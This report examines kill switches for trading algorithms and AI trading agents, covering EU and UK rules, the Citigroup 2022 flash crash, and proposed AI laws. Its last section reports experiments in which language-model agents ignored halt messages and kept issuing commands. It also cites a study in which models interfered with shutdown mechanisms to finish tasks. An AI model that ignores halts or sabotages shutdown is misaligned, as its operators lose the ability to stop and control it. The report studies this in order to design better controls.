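Cancelling all of an agent's orders can leave a firm with a risk it meant to offset. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of stock-index futures and hedges them by selling matching shares in small orders, so that a gain on one side covers a loss on the other. If a kill switch stops the agent after it has sold $6 million of shares, the firm is left with $4 million of unhedged futures, and a 2 percent fall in the market would cost it $80,000.

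In its 2013 letter, FIA warned that a kill switch that blocks risk-reducing orders adds undue risk to the market. KCG, Knight Capital's successor, told the CFTC that trading firms alone should set the limits that trigger a switch, because only a firm knows its positions across all markets. KCG is right that an exchange sees only part of a hedge. But Knight's risk monitor was inaccurate during the firm's failure, and a firm's knowledge of its positions is least reliable in the emergencies kill switches are meant for.

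One reply to the objection is to stop only part of the firm's trading. A kill on one Sender Comp leaves the firm's other connections open, so a trader can finish the hedge by hand. This works if the firm knows which agent is at fault, but Knight's staff did not know.

Another option is to let through only orders that reduce risk. FIA's 2024 guide includes this option, though CME's list of blocked messages makes no exception for such orders. KCG proposed that a firm's own systems switch to risk-reducing orders when its total risk passes a limit, with supervisors able to stop trading entirely. This would be harder for an exchange. In the example, buying back shares would look like a reduction on the stock exchange, where the firm has sold $6 million of them, but it would undo the hedge. A faulty agent could also keep trading at bad prices as long as each order made a position smaller.

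The strength of the objection depends on how fast the faulty agent is trading. At $5,000 a second, the rate in the earlier worked example, an agent needs more than 13 minutes to trade $4 million in error, so spending a minute on the hedge before pressing the switch may be worthwhile. At Knight's average rate of $2.5 million a second, an agent would trade that amount in 1.6 seconds.

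## What trading and AI law requires of a stop

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have their own kill switch, even if their exchanges offer one. The main text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, sets out how investment firms must test, supervise and stop their trading algorithms. It has rules for every stage of a halt but sets a limit in seconds only for detection.

### The EU rules for trading firms, stage by stage

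| Stage | Article | What the firm must do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 16 | Generate an alert when an algorithm trades in an unexpected way | Within five seconds of "the relevant event" |
| Escalation | 16 | Have a process for remedial action after an alert | "As soon as possible" |
| Propagation and drain | 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all venues | "Immediately" |
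| Confirmation | 17 | Compare its own records with those of exchanges and brokers | In real time, if they supply the data in real time |

Article 16 does not define the relevant event that starts the five-second limit, so an alert can meet the limit and still arrive long after the harm began. If a firm's monitor sends an alert when a position passes $2 million, an agent that trades $5,000 a second in error would take 400 seconds to reach that size, and the alert could arrive 405 seconds after the first harmful trade. At Knight's average rate of $2.5 million a second, the position would pass $2 million in under a second, and another $12.5 million could trade before the alert was due.

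Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team independent of that trader to monitor it in real time. The firm must also periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other "in time" in an emergency. These tests are close to a drill of the escalation stage, but the article doesn't specify how quickly anyone has to answer.

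Article 15 requires a firm to limit how many times a strategy can repeat. Once the strategy reaches the limit, the system must switch off without waiting for anyone to decide, and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. Such a limit might have caught Knight's router, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. But the firm sets the limit, and a busy firm has reasons to set it high.

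Article 12 defines the kill function as the ability to cancel orders and doesn't mention blocking new ones, so an agent that is still connected could replace the orders the firm has just cancelled. Article 14 requires a plan for shutting down the algorithm itself "where appropriate" and for managing any orders and positions left over. The firm must also be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading. This requirement can conflict with stopping immediately, because the quickest stop may withdraw thousands of orders that other traders were relying on.

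Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader or desk, is behind each order. A firm needs this information to stop one agent and leave the others running. Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where their new positions came from.

Firms must test these arrangements every year. Under Article 10, the tests must show that the controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This condition is useful because a kill command that works on a quiet system may have to wait behind other messages on a busy one. But neither Article 10 nor Article 14 requires the firm to time the halt.

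### Why alerts have a number and actions do not

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets the same limit for trading venues, which must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. A venue must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The regulation sets no time limit for these cancellations, but each venue must publish a policy on their timing. It does set a target of resuming trading within about two hours of a disruption.

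The preamble explains the difference. Alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technology allows, which the Commission took to mean within five seconds. Action should follow "as soon as possible", but only as far as reasonable efficiency and reasonable spending on systems allow. On that reading, a slow halt could comply if speeding it up would cost too much. The preamble concerns venues, but the rules for trading firms also say "as soon as possible".

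The UK kept the European Commission's text for trading firms when it left the EU, and can now amend it separately. As of June 2026, the UK had last changed the chapter on stopping and testing in October 2025, when it reworded Article 9, on annual self-assessments. Articles 12 and 16 were still dated January 2021, and the UK's five-second limit has the same wording as the EU original.

### What supervisors have added

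In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing on how national regulators should supervise algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). It draws on a review that followed a 2022 flash crash (a sudden plunge in prices) in the Nordic markets. The briefing lists using the kill function as one possible response to an alert but sets no time limit.

ESMA is more specific about testing. It considers it good practice for firms to think about retesting an algorithm whenever they change the "kill switch logic", the alert triggers or an outside supplier, or retrain a machine-learning component. A new version of the language model behind an agent seems to belong on that list. Retesting after each change could also catch the problem Pan describes, in which several teams each add a few seconds to the halt, but only if the firm times the halt during the test.

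Many trading agents will run on another company's model or platform. ESMA expects a firm that outsources its algorithms to keep the "unconditional capacity" to suspend or terminate trading without the supplier's consent or help. A firm that must ask a vendor to stop its agent would not meet that standard, but one that can block the agent's orders at its own gateway might.

The trading rules cover AI without mentioning it. ESMA counts using software to determine an order's price, timing or size as algorithmic trading, even if a trader has to approve the order before it goes out. If a broker gives a customer's agent direct electronic access to an exchange and the customer is not an investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for compliance.

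There is little public evidence on how well firms meet these duties. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls for checking orders before sending them, and many ran the checks on internal servers that orders could not bypass if they failed. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market scenarios, and some firms had not documented who was responsible for which control.

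The published findings don't mention kill switches, so they don't show whether any of the ten firms had tested one or how long a halt took. The FCA said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had asked two firms for attestations (formal assurances that a firm will fix a problem). It had made no further data requests since the review.

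### The AI Act's stop button does not cover trading agents

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act appears to fit a runaway agent exactly. According to Perez, it requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". The company that supplies the system must build in this stop function.

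Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently not among them. The article therefore does not apply to a trading agent, and no date is set from which it will. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year, so this could change. An agent designed to deal directly with people may have to tell them that it is an AI, but that duty does not concern stopping.

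The legal basis for a trading firm's kill switch is Article 12 of the trading regulation, not Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 12 specifies what the firm must be able to cancel and at which venues, and requires that it can do so immediately. Article 14 sets no time limit, and the Act does not explain what a safe state is. For an agent halfway through a hedge, a safe state could mean having no open orders, which would require it to cancel them, or having finished the hedge, which would require it to keep trading.

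### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut the system down. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

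Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

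The revenue test would probably exclude an agent that a trading firm built for its own use. The bill could still affect trading firms through the companies whose models they rent. If the government ordered one of those models shut down, every trading agent that depended on it would stop making decisions at about the same time. Their resting orders would stay on the exchanges, and some agents would leave hedges unfinished. A government order is also far too slow to contain an ordinary trading fault, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in less time than two cabinet departments need to consult each other.

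### What Perez counted

Perez's study took roughly 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents using a fixed set of questions, without access to each other's answers. Perez kept the 1,213 incidents in which the AI was central to the harm.

| Outcome | Incidents |
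|---|---|
| A company decided to withdraw or suspend the system | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked | 32 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 |
| No stop, because the technology did not exist | 126 |

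The first five rows total 241 stops, about 20 percent of the incidents. Only 32 of the stops came from what an engineer would call a kill switch.

The finding that agentic systems mostly lacked the technology for a stop is weak evidence about trading. It rests on 35 incidents. Of the 30 with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. A car that fails to recognise a hazard needs technology that nobody has built, whereas order gateways and exchange kill switches already exist. For economic harms, 128 of 139 gaps were legal. However, Perez classified harms from AI-generated content such as deepfakes as legal gaps by convention, which raises that share with cases that have little in common with a faulty trading agent.

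The coding is also uncertain. The two models' codes for what had stopped a system matched in about 80 percent of incidents, and their codes for whether a stop had been feasible matched in about 60 percent. Perez resolved the differences using rules he had set beforehand. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases in which the codes had matched, he changed five. The classification by autonomy was among the least reliable.

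The largest limitation for halt latency is that the database contains only reported incidents. If a trading firm stops a faulty agent in two seconds and loses nothing, nobody is likely to report it, so the 20 percent is not the success rate of attempts to stop AI systems. The results also don't include how long the stops took.

Perez then surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The power to stop a system under the Korean act applies to imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so it would not cover a trading loss.

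His survey excludes laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. That criterion also excludes the EU trading rules, which contain a binding duty to have a kill function. His count of seven out of forty therefore understates the law on stopping trading agents, at least in the EU and the UK.

Where AI law sets deadlines, they are much longer than a trading halt. In California, a provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Under the EU AI Act, the operator of a high-risk system that breaks the rules has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it.

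### Should the law set a number for the whole chain?

A supervisor can't easily test a firm against the word "immediately". A firm whose gateway blocks orders in half a second and a firm whose stop command takes three minutes, as it would with the slowest settings in Pan's example, could both state that they stop immediately. The supervisor might not discover the difference until after an accident. At Knight's average rate, the slower firm would make nearly $450 million of trades in the extra time. The SEC's order against Knight also doesn't set a measurable time limit for stopping.

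One argument for requiring firms to stop "immediately", rather than within a fixed time, is that they differ in how fast they can stop. A market maker on one exchange can reasonably be expected to stop in milliseconds, while a broker with customers on thirty venues has to wait for the slowest venue. Halt latency also depends partly on the exchange and other traders, which the firm can't control. A fixed limit loose enough for every firm would let the fastest ones slow down and still comply.

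Despite these differences, the Commission applied the five-second limit to alerts at firms of every size. It reasoned that an alert should be as fast as technology allows. That reasoning applies equally to propagation, which depends on software rather than judgement.

The more serious difficulty with a numerical limit is that firms could design to the test. If the limit ran from the halt command, a firm could meet it by logging the command late, timing only its fastest connection, or running the test at night when few orders are open. A limit on the full stopping time, measured from the first harmful action, would be even harder to apply, because a firm often can't identify that action until it has investigated. Staff working against a deadline might also halt trading because of weak evidence or abandon a hedge they needed another minute to finish.

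A numerical time limit therefore makes most sense for propagation alone, because the firm controls most of that stage and can measure it. A rule could require the test to cover every connection at the doubled message volume that Article 10 already uses.

A limit on how much money a firm can trade in error before the block takes effect would suit different firms better than a limit in seconds. If the limit were $1 million, a firm whose agent trades $5,000 a second would have 200 seconds to notice the fault, decide what to do and block new orders. If the agent traded $2.5 million a second, the firm would have only 0.4 seconds, so it would need an automatic limit. Article 15 already requires firms to set risk limits based on their capital and to block orders that would threaten those limits.

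Regulators could also begin by requiring firms to report their own halt times. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy that Perez includes in his survey, requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step takes to reach every endpoint. If trading firms had to report the same figure for each of their connections, supervisors could question the slow ones without setting one limit for all firms. They could also use these measurements to choose a limit later. Neither the ESMA briefing nor the FCA's published review contains such measurements.

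## Citigroup, 2022, and a halt timed to the second

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's main London trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares and instead created a set of orders worth $444 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the remaining orders, just under 14 minutes after the selling began. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined the company a total of about £62 million. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, and its *Final Notice* (2024) gives the times of several of the morning's events to the second. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details of what the trader saw on the screen.

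The algorithm that sold the shares was conventional and worked as designed, but it was carrying out a mistaken instruction. Knight had no procedure for halting its router, whereas Citigroup's trader could cancel the orders from the desk, and two teams were supposed to be watching for trouble.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked to sell futures on a global share index. The trade would expose Citigroup to a fall in those shares, so the trader planned to hedge part of the risk by selling European shares.

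A tool for calculating how much of each stock to sell was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader chose a ready-made index of European shares in PTE, the desk's order-entry system. PTE let traders enter the size of a sale in dollars or in index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket, a group of orders sent together, was more than 7,600 times the intended size. It covered 349 stocks in 13 countries.

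The trader then checked a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 08:56 PTE opened a pop-up with 711 warnings. It showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The list mixed 65 warnings about hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, with warnings about soft blocks, which a trader can. The options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list.

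One soft block was a $100 million limit on the value of a whole basket. The market data it needed was missing, so its warning, at the bottom of the list, was only that PTE could not find the total.

According to the FCA, a second box then displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and required final confirmation. The trader clicked OK. The PRA does not mention this box, but the total it displayed means that missing data did not hide the size of the basket at the last step.

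In 2013, Citigroup introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket at its New York desk, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the accident.

### The morning on the clock

PTE sent the orders to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which split them into child orders and scheduled the selling over the rest of the day.

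| Time | Event | Point |
|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the algorithms hands over to another desk | |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the pop-up | Before t0 |
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts to process the orders | t0 |
| 08:56:40–08:56:46 | CitiSmart generates 284 alerts about large orders | t1 |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position | |
| Between 09:07 and 09:10:30 | The trader first tries to cancel | t2, no exact time |
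| 09:10:30 | The trader succeeds in cancelling | t3, and approximately t4 |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk | |
| About 13:30 | The second team follows up, having had no reply | |

The first alert came in the same second as the first orders, well within the five seconds that UK rules allow. Six seconds later there was an alert for each of the 284 orders that CitiSmart had accepted, because each was worth more than $25 million. The monitoring screen showed that all the orders came from one desk and one trader.

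At least 614 seconds of the full 830-second stopping time, or 74 percent, passed between the last of the 284 alerts and the moment the trader noticed the problem. This time counts as escalation, although nobody escalated anything during it. The trader found the error without help from the alerts, after opening a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected the screen to show that the desk was long $1.075 billion, a position that would gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed that the desk was short $800 million, mostly in European shares, and that the short position was growing quickly.

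The halt latency is less certain. The PRA writes that the trader cancelled the order "after several attempts", but neither regulator gives the time of the first attempt or explains why it failed. The latency was at most 30 seconds if the trader spent three minutes finding the mistake in PTE, but it could have been more than three minutes if the trader found the mistake immediately and spent most of that time on a cancel function that wasn't working properly.

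The drain is also uncertain. Some child orders may have been at the exchanges at 09:10:30, but neither regulator reports any later fills.

### Why nobody acted on the alerts

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored the orders that Citigroup's own traders sent to CitiSmart. Its staff were on scheduled leave that morning, a UK public holiday, and the FCA found that the team had been one person short for a year. The desk handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk at 08:48, less than nine minutes before the alerts began.

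That desk usually looked after orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from Citigroup's own desks. When European shares fell, clients contacted it to ask what was happening. Its staff called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause while the 284 alerts were on a screen they were supposed to be monitoring. They learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled.

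A second team monitored all of Citigroup's electronic trading for signs of a disorderly market. CitiSmart had sent 234 alerts about orders it had suspended because of the rate of messages, and the team's software filtered out 226 of them. The remaining eight covered only a small part of the money involved. Neither regulator explains what the filter was for. If its purpose was to keep repetitive alerts off the screen, it hid the number of alerts, which was the main sign that something unusual was happening.

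The team sent its e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, to the same covering desk that had missed the first set of alerts. If the halt had depended on that e-mail, Citigroup would have sold about $3.5 billion of shares by the time the team sent it, assuming selling continued at its average rate.

Earlier incidents at Citigroup suggest that staff had become used to unhelpful warnings. In 2018 a desk missed an alert about a rejected sell order until the market had closed, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them one after another. In November 2020 a trader dismissed a PTE pop-up that signaled a real problem, and explained that traders often received it because of issues with market data and price limits. Internal auditors reported that year that nobody in the region was checking whether traders' overrides of soft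 blocks were appropriate.

The 284 alerts all described one event, so sending more would not have solved this problem. A single message stating that one trader had just sent $189 billion of orders would have been much harder to overlook, and the monitoring system already had the information needed to generate it.

The two regulators differ on how much a prompt response would have helped. According to the PRA, the trader could have been told and the trade "immediately cancelled". The FCA says only that escalating the alerts may have led to an earlier cancellation. The FCA's claim is easier to defend because the trader needed up to three and a half minutes to cancel even after seeing the position.

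Even a good response from the covering desk would probably have come too late to prevent the fall in the market. BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reports that Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8 percent in five minutes, before 10:00 in Sweden (09:00 in London), which was less than three and a half minutes after the selling began. The holiday had reduced liquidity (the amount other traders were ready to buy and sell) by about a quarter, which made the market more fragile on a morning when the usual monitoring desk was away. One investor told BloombergQuint that other firms' algorithms had made the fall worse. If the covering desk had read the alerts, phoned the trader and had the orders cancelled within four minutes, Citigroup would have avoided about $1 billion of sales, assuming it sold at the average rate, but the worst of the fall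 would already have happened.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt company €12.975 million because its controls had not kept erroneous orders out of the market (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, as Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reports, but it remained responsible for its own controls.

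### What the last minutes cost

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 830 seconds between the first orders and the cancellation:

$1,400,000,000 ÷ 830 s ≈ $1.7 million per second

This is about two-thirds of the average rate at which Knight built up its positions. The regulators give the moment when the trader noticed the problem only to the minute, so it could have been at any time from 09:07:00 to 09:07:59. The trader therefore took between about 150 and 210 seconds to cancel:

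150 s × $1.69 million ≈ $250 million  
210 s × $1.69 million ≈ $355 million

These figures are sales totals. Citigroup lost 3.4 percent of the value it sold, so at that rate the delay cost it about $9 million to $12 million.

The rate was not constant, because the algorithm varied the size of its orders with the time of day and CitiSmart was suspending some of them. As a rough check, if the $800 million on the trader's risk screen consisted only of the erroneous sales, Citigroup sold the other $600 million after 09:07, at $3 million to $4 million a second. The delay would then account for more than 40 percent of all the shares sold. But the screen may have included other positions or lagged behind the market, so $600 million is a guess at the upper end.

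On either estimate, the delay between noticing the error and cancelling the orders was expensive. During that time, someone knew exactly what was wrong and was trying to stop it, so a cancel function that worked the first time might have saved much of this money. Acting on the first alerts would have saved more. At the average rate of sales, cancelling the orders a minute after they started would have limited sales to about $100 million.

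### What the automatic controls stopped

Automatic controls at several stages stopped most of the $444 billion well before it could be sold. The FCA gives the fullest breakdown.

| What stopped the orders | Orders | Value | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion | Before they left PTE |
| CitiSmart's checks on arrival | 7 | $7 billion | Before the algorithm accepted them |
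| Four controls in CitiSmart | 242 | $163 billion | During the selling |
| The trader | 42 | $24.6 billion | 13 minutes 50 seconds after the selling began |

The first three rows add up to $418 billion, or 94 percent of the basket. The hard blocks had no halt latency because they rejected the orders before any selling started. The four controls in CitiSmart were slower. When the trader cancelled, 283 of the 284 orders had already sold some shares, so at least 241 of the 242 suspended orders had begun to trade before CitiSmart suspended them. Neither regulator gives the time of each suspension, so the number of seconds these controls took is unknown. But they suspended more than six times as much by value as the trader cancelled, without anyone having to read an alert.

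One of the four controls suspended an order if the stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. It suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent when markets became volatile in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. Both regulators concluded that the old threshold would have reduced the sales, and Citigroup restored it within days.

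The controls worked as well as they did partly because the mistake was so large. If the basket had been 100 times the intended size, it would have been worth $5.8 billion, an average of $17 million for each of the 349 orders. That average is below the $25 million that triggered the alerts and far below the $2 billion hard block on a single order. Most of the orders might have gone through without an alert, even though their total would have been four times what Citigroup actually sold.

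Suspending an order is also a weaker stop than cancelling it. The Algorithmic Service Desk was authorised to release suspended orders back to the market, and the covering desk could resume those that the price control had suspended. The PRA writes in one place that the trader cancelled the "unsuspended" orders, but the FCA writes that the trader cancelled the entire order. If the PRA's wording is exact, suspended orders worth $163 billion were still in the system after 09:10:30, and a mistaken release could have restarted the selling.

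The regulators' other figures differ mostly because they count at different points. The PRA values the orders in CitiSmart at $196 billion, the amount PTE sent. The FCA's public summary uses $189 billion because it leaves out seven orders that CitiSmart rejected for stocks with missing data or closed markets. The FCA therefore gives the amount blocked as $255 billion, the sum of the first two rows of the table.

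### Testing one system at a time

Citigroup tested the controls within each system but never followed an order through all the systems. The PRA repeatedly criticised this, as had the outside expert it required Citigroup to appoint. If a tester overrode a soft block in PTE, the test ended, and nobody checked what the order would do in CitiSmart or at an exchange.

Several of the failures on 2 May occurred between systems or between a system and its users. PTE warned the trader and then let the order through, and CitiSmart accepted it and sent alerts to a screen, where nobody acted on them. Each system did roughly what its designers intended. Testers could have exposed the missing limit by entering an oversized basket with the price feed switched off, overriding the warnings and following the orders downstream. To uncover the monitoring failure and the trouble with cancelling, they would also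 have had to include the monitoring desks and the cancel command.

An accident at Citigroup a year earlier had a similar cause. In January 2021 the company decided to switch off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them at an earlier stage. A software bug also switched off the router's limit on duplicate orders, and nobody noticed for four months. In May 2021 the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The disabled limit was also supposed to generate the alert, so Citigroup's monitoring teams did not notice the orders. The exchange discovered the problem at 14:27.

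The router had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time Citigroup's technical staff obtained the Electronic Execution desk's approval and cancelled the parent order, at or before 14:45. At 600 orders a second, that takes about 30 minutes, so the fault probably began at around 14:15. If so, detection took about 12 minutes, and everything after it took up to 18 more. The PRA does not record how much of that time was spent getting approval and how much cancelling the order.

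Citigroup's auditors warned in 2018 that weaknesses in electronic trading could prevent the company from properly monitoring whether someone had activated a kill switch. Neither regulator mentions anyone using a kill switch on 2 May.

The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms suggests that other firms have similar weaknesses. It found that firms using algorithms from an outside supplier relied on the supplier to run the simulations, which may leave the connection to the firm's own systems untested. At some firms, a few staff had to handle a large volume of alerts. Those alerts concerned possible market abuse, which firms can investigate afterwards, whereas an alert about a runaway order loses most of its value within minutes.

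## Halting trading agents built on language models

The algorithms at Knight and Citigroup could not take instructions in words, so someone had to cancel or cut off their orders. An operator can tell a language-model agent to stop, but the agent may read the message and carry on. Each decision can also take minutes. A pause that works only between decisions takes effect only after the current one finishes, and the agent's resting orders can keep filling in the meantime.

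### Telling an agent to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Thamilvendhan Munirathinam tested whether language-model agents obey a halt message. The agents had a login to a server and the routine job of checking its disk use, memory use, load and which programs used the most processor time, then writing a summary. Each agent chose its own commands, which could read information but not change anything.

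After its first or second command, the agent received a message telling it to stop issuing commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. In half of the runs, the message came at the end of a command's output, where a server could put it. In the other half, it arrived as a new message in the conversation, like an instruction from a user. Munirathinam later repeated the version with the message in the command's output, using a model from Google.

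| Model | Where the halt appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini (repeat) | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The two OpenAI models did not stop in any of the first 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was nearly all the work that remained, since the whole check usually took about four.

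The agents noticed the stop message more often when it was placed in the conversation, but they were no more likely to obey it. They typically finished the check, wrote the summary and only then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop. A more prominent warning would therefore not have stopped these two models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of the 20 runs with a halt message. It completed the check in all ten runs without one, so it was responding to the message rather than finishing early. With so few runs, its true stopping rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

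Munirathinam concedes that an agent that runs two more harmless commands and then reports the halt may be wrapping up rather than defying the operator. The difference hardly matters on a read-only server check, but a trading agent that wraps up by finishing its task buys the rest of the shares after the stop command.

It was easier to keep agents from starting. When a login notice said the server was off limits, four of the five models tested withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. (The fifth, Llama 3.3, mostly failed to connect.) But in a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs after its instructions said the server's owner had authorised the check. A trading agent's instructions normally authorise it to trade, so its situation is closer to the second test. A notice asking agents to slow down had no measurable effect on how many commands they ran, which suggests that a firm can't rely on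 such a request to slow a faulty agent's trading.

The experiment did not involve trading, and the main models it tested are old. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that TradingAgents, a popular open-source research system, now uses GPT-6 Sol by default. Newer models may obey more often, but this is not guaranteed. In another part of the study, on a simulated task, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs, while five other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in a total of 8 out of 100. A firm would have to test the model it uses and retest whenever the model changes.

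Munirathinam cites a 2025 experiment in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish warned language models mid-task that their computing environment was about to shut down. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the task, in one case up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The control that stops a trading agent should therefore be kept where the agent can't change it.

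### Turning commands into seconds

A rough conversion from Munirathinam's count of commands to seconds multiplies the agent's further actions by the time each step takes:

T = w + n × s

The time until the agent's last new action is T = w + ns, where w is the time before the agent reads the halt message, n is the number of further steps it takes and s is the length of a step. T doesn't include any drain. Excluding w, 2.5 further steps take 12.5 seconds at 5 seconds a step, two and a half minutes at 60 seconds and ten minutes at 240 seconds.

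The weak part of this estimate is n. The agents in the experiment stopped after 2.5 commands because they ran out of work, and a trading agent may have much more left to do. If it is buying shares in 20 orders, one a minute, and ignores a halt that arrives after the second order, it sends 18 more over about 18 minutes. An agent that trades continuously has no last step, so n keeps growing until someone blocks the agent.

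### How long a decision takes

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for language-model trading agents and timed one of them, TradingAgents. It imitates a trading firm, with language-model agents acting as analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers that discuss each trade. Over five runs, the median decision took more than 240 seconds. This is a lower bound for the system, because Wang and Saxena used the smallest model it supports and its shortest reasoning setting. Ten of the 15 designs have several agents that wait for each other's messages, but a design with a single agent could be much quicker.

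The simulator in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) queries the model every 60 seconds during a 12-minute trading session. This interval determines how long the agent goes without checking the market. It doesn't measure how fast the model can decide, because the researchers chose it.

How much of an agent's decision time counts toward the halt latency depends on where the software checks for a pause. Suppose an agent takes 240 seconds to make each decision and sends its order at the end, and the operator presses pause 30 seconds into a decision.

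| Where the software checks for a pause | Last new order |
|---|---|
| At the start of each decision | 210 seconds after the command |
| Just before the agent sends an order | None, once the agent's software has the new setting |
| At the order gateway | None, once the gateway has the new setting |

With the first design, a pause command sent at a random moment takes effect after 120 seconds on average and 240 at most. The second design removes this wait by adding one check, even though the model keeps running for another three and a half minutes. But it depends on the agent's own software, and a programmer must have put the check before every tool that can send an order. The gateway blocks orders even if that software is faulty.

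None of these checks affects resting orders. Suppose the agent has an order to buy 1,000 shares at $50 when bad news cuts their value to $45. Other traders can immediately sell to it at $50, and the firm loses $5,000 whether the agent is generating a response or paused. A conventional algorithm might have cancelled the order within milliseconds of the news. A language-model agent that reads market data every four minutes needs other software to cancel the order that quickly.

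An agent that breaks down has the same problem. In TradeGauntlet, the simulator treats any model reply it can't read as a decision to hold. Nandi and colleagues found such replies in 98 of 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 20 of 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Holding is a sensible default because it sends no new orders, but it leaves existing orders open.

A faster model would shorten the wait between steps, but it would also let a faulty agent send more orders before anyone noticed. An agent that decides every 60 seconds can send four times as many orders as one that decides every 240 seconds. If the operator takes ten minutes to notice the fault, the extra orders matter more than the three minutes saved on the wait.

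### Blocking the agent from outside

Munirathinam also tried ending the agent's loop from outside the model. A language model can't run commands itself. The software around it runs them and gives the model the results. Munirathinam changed this software to search every result for the halt message and end the loop as soon as it found one, so the model never got another turn.

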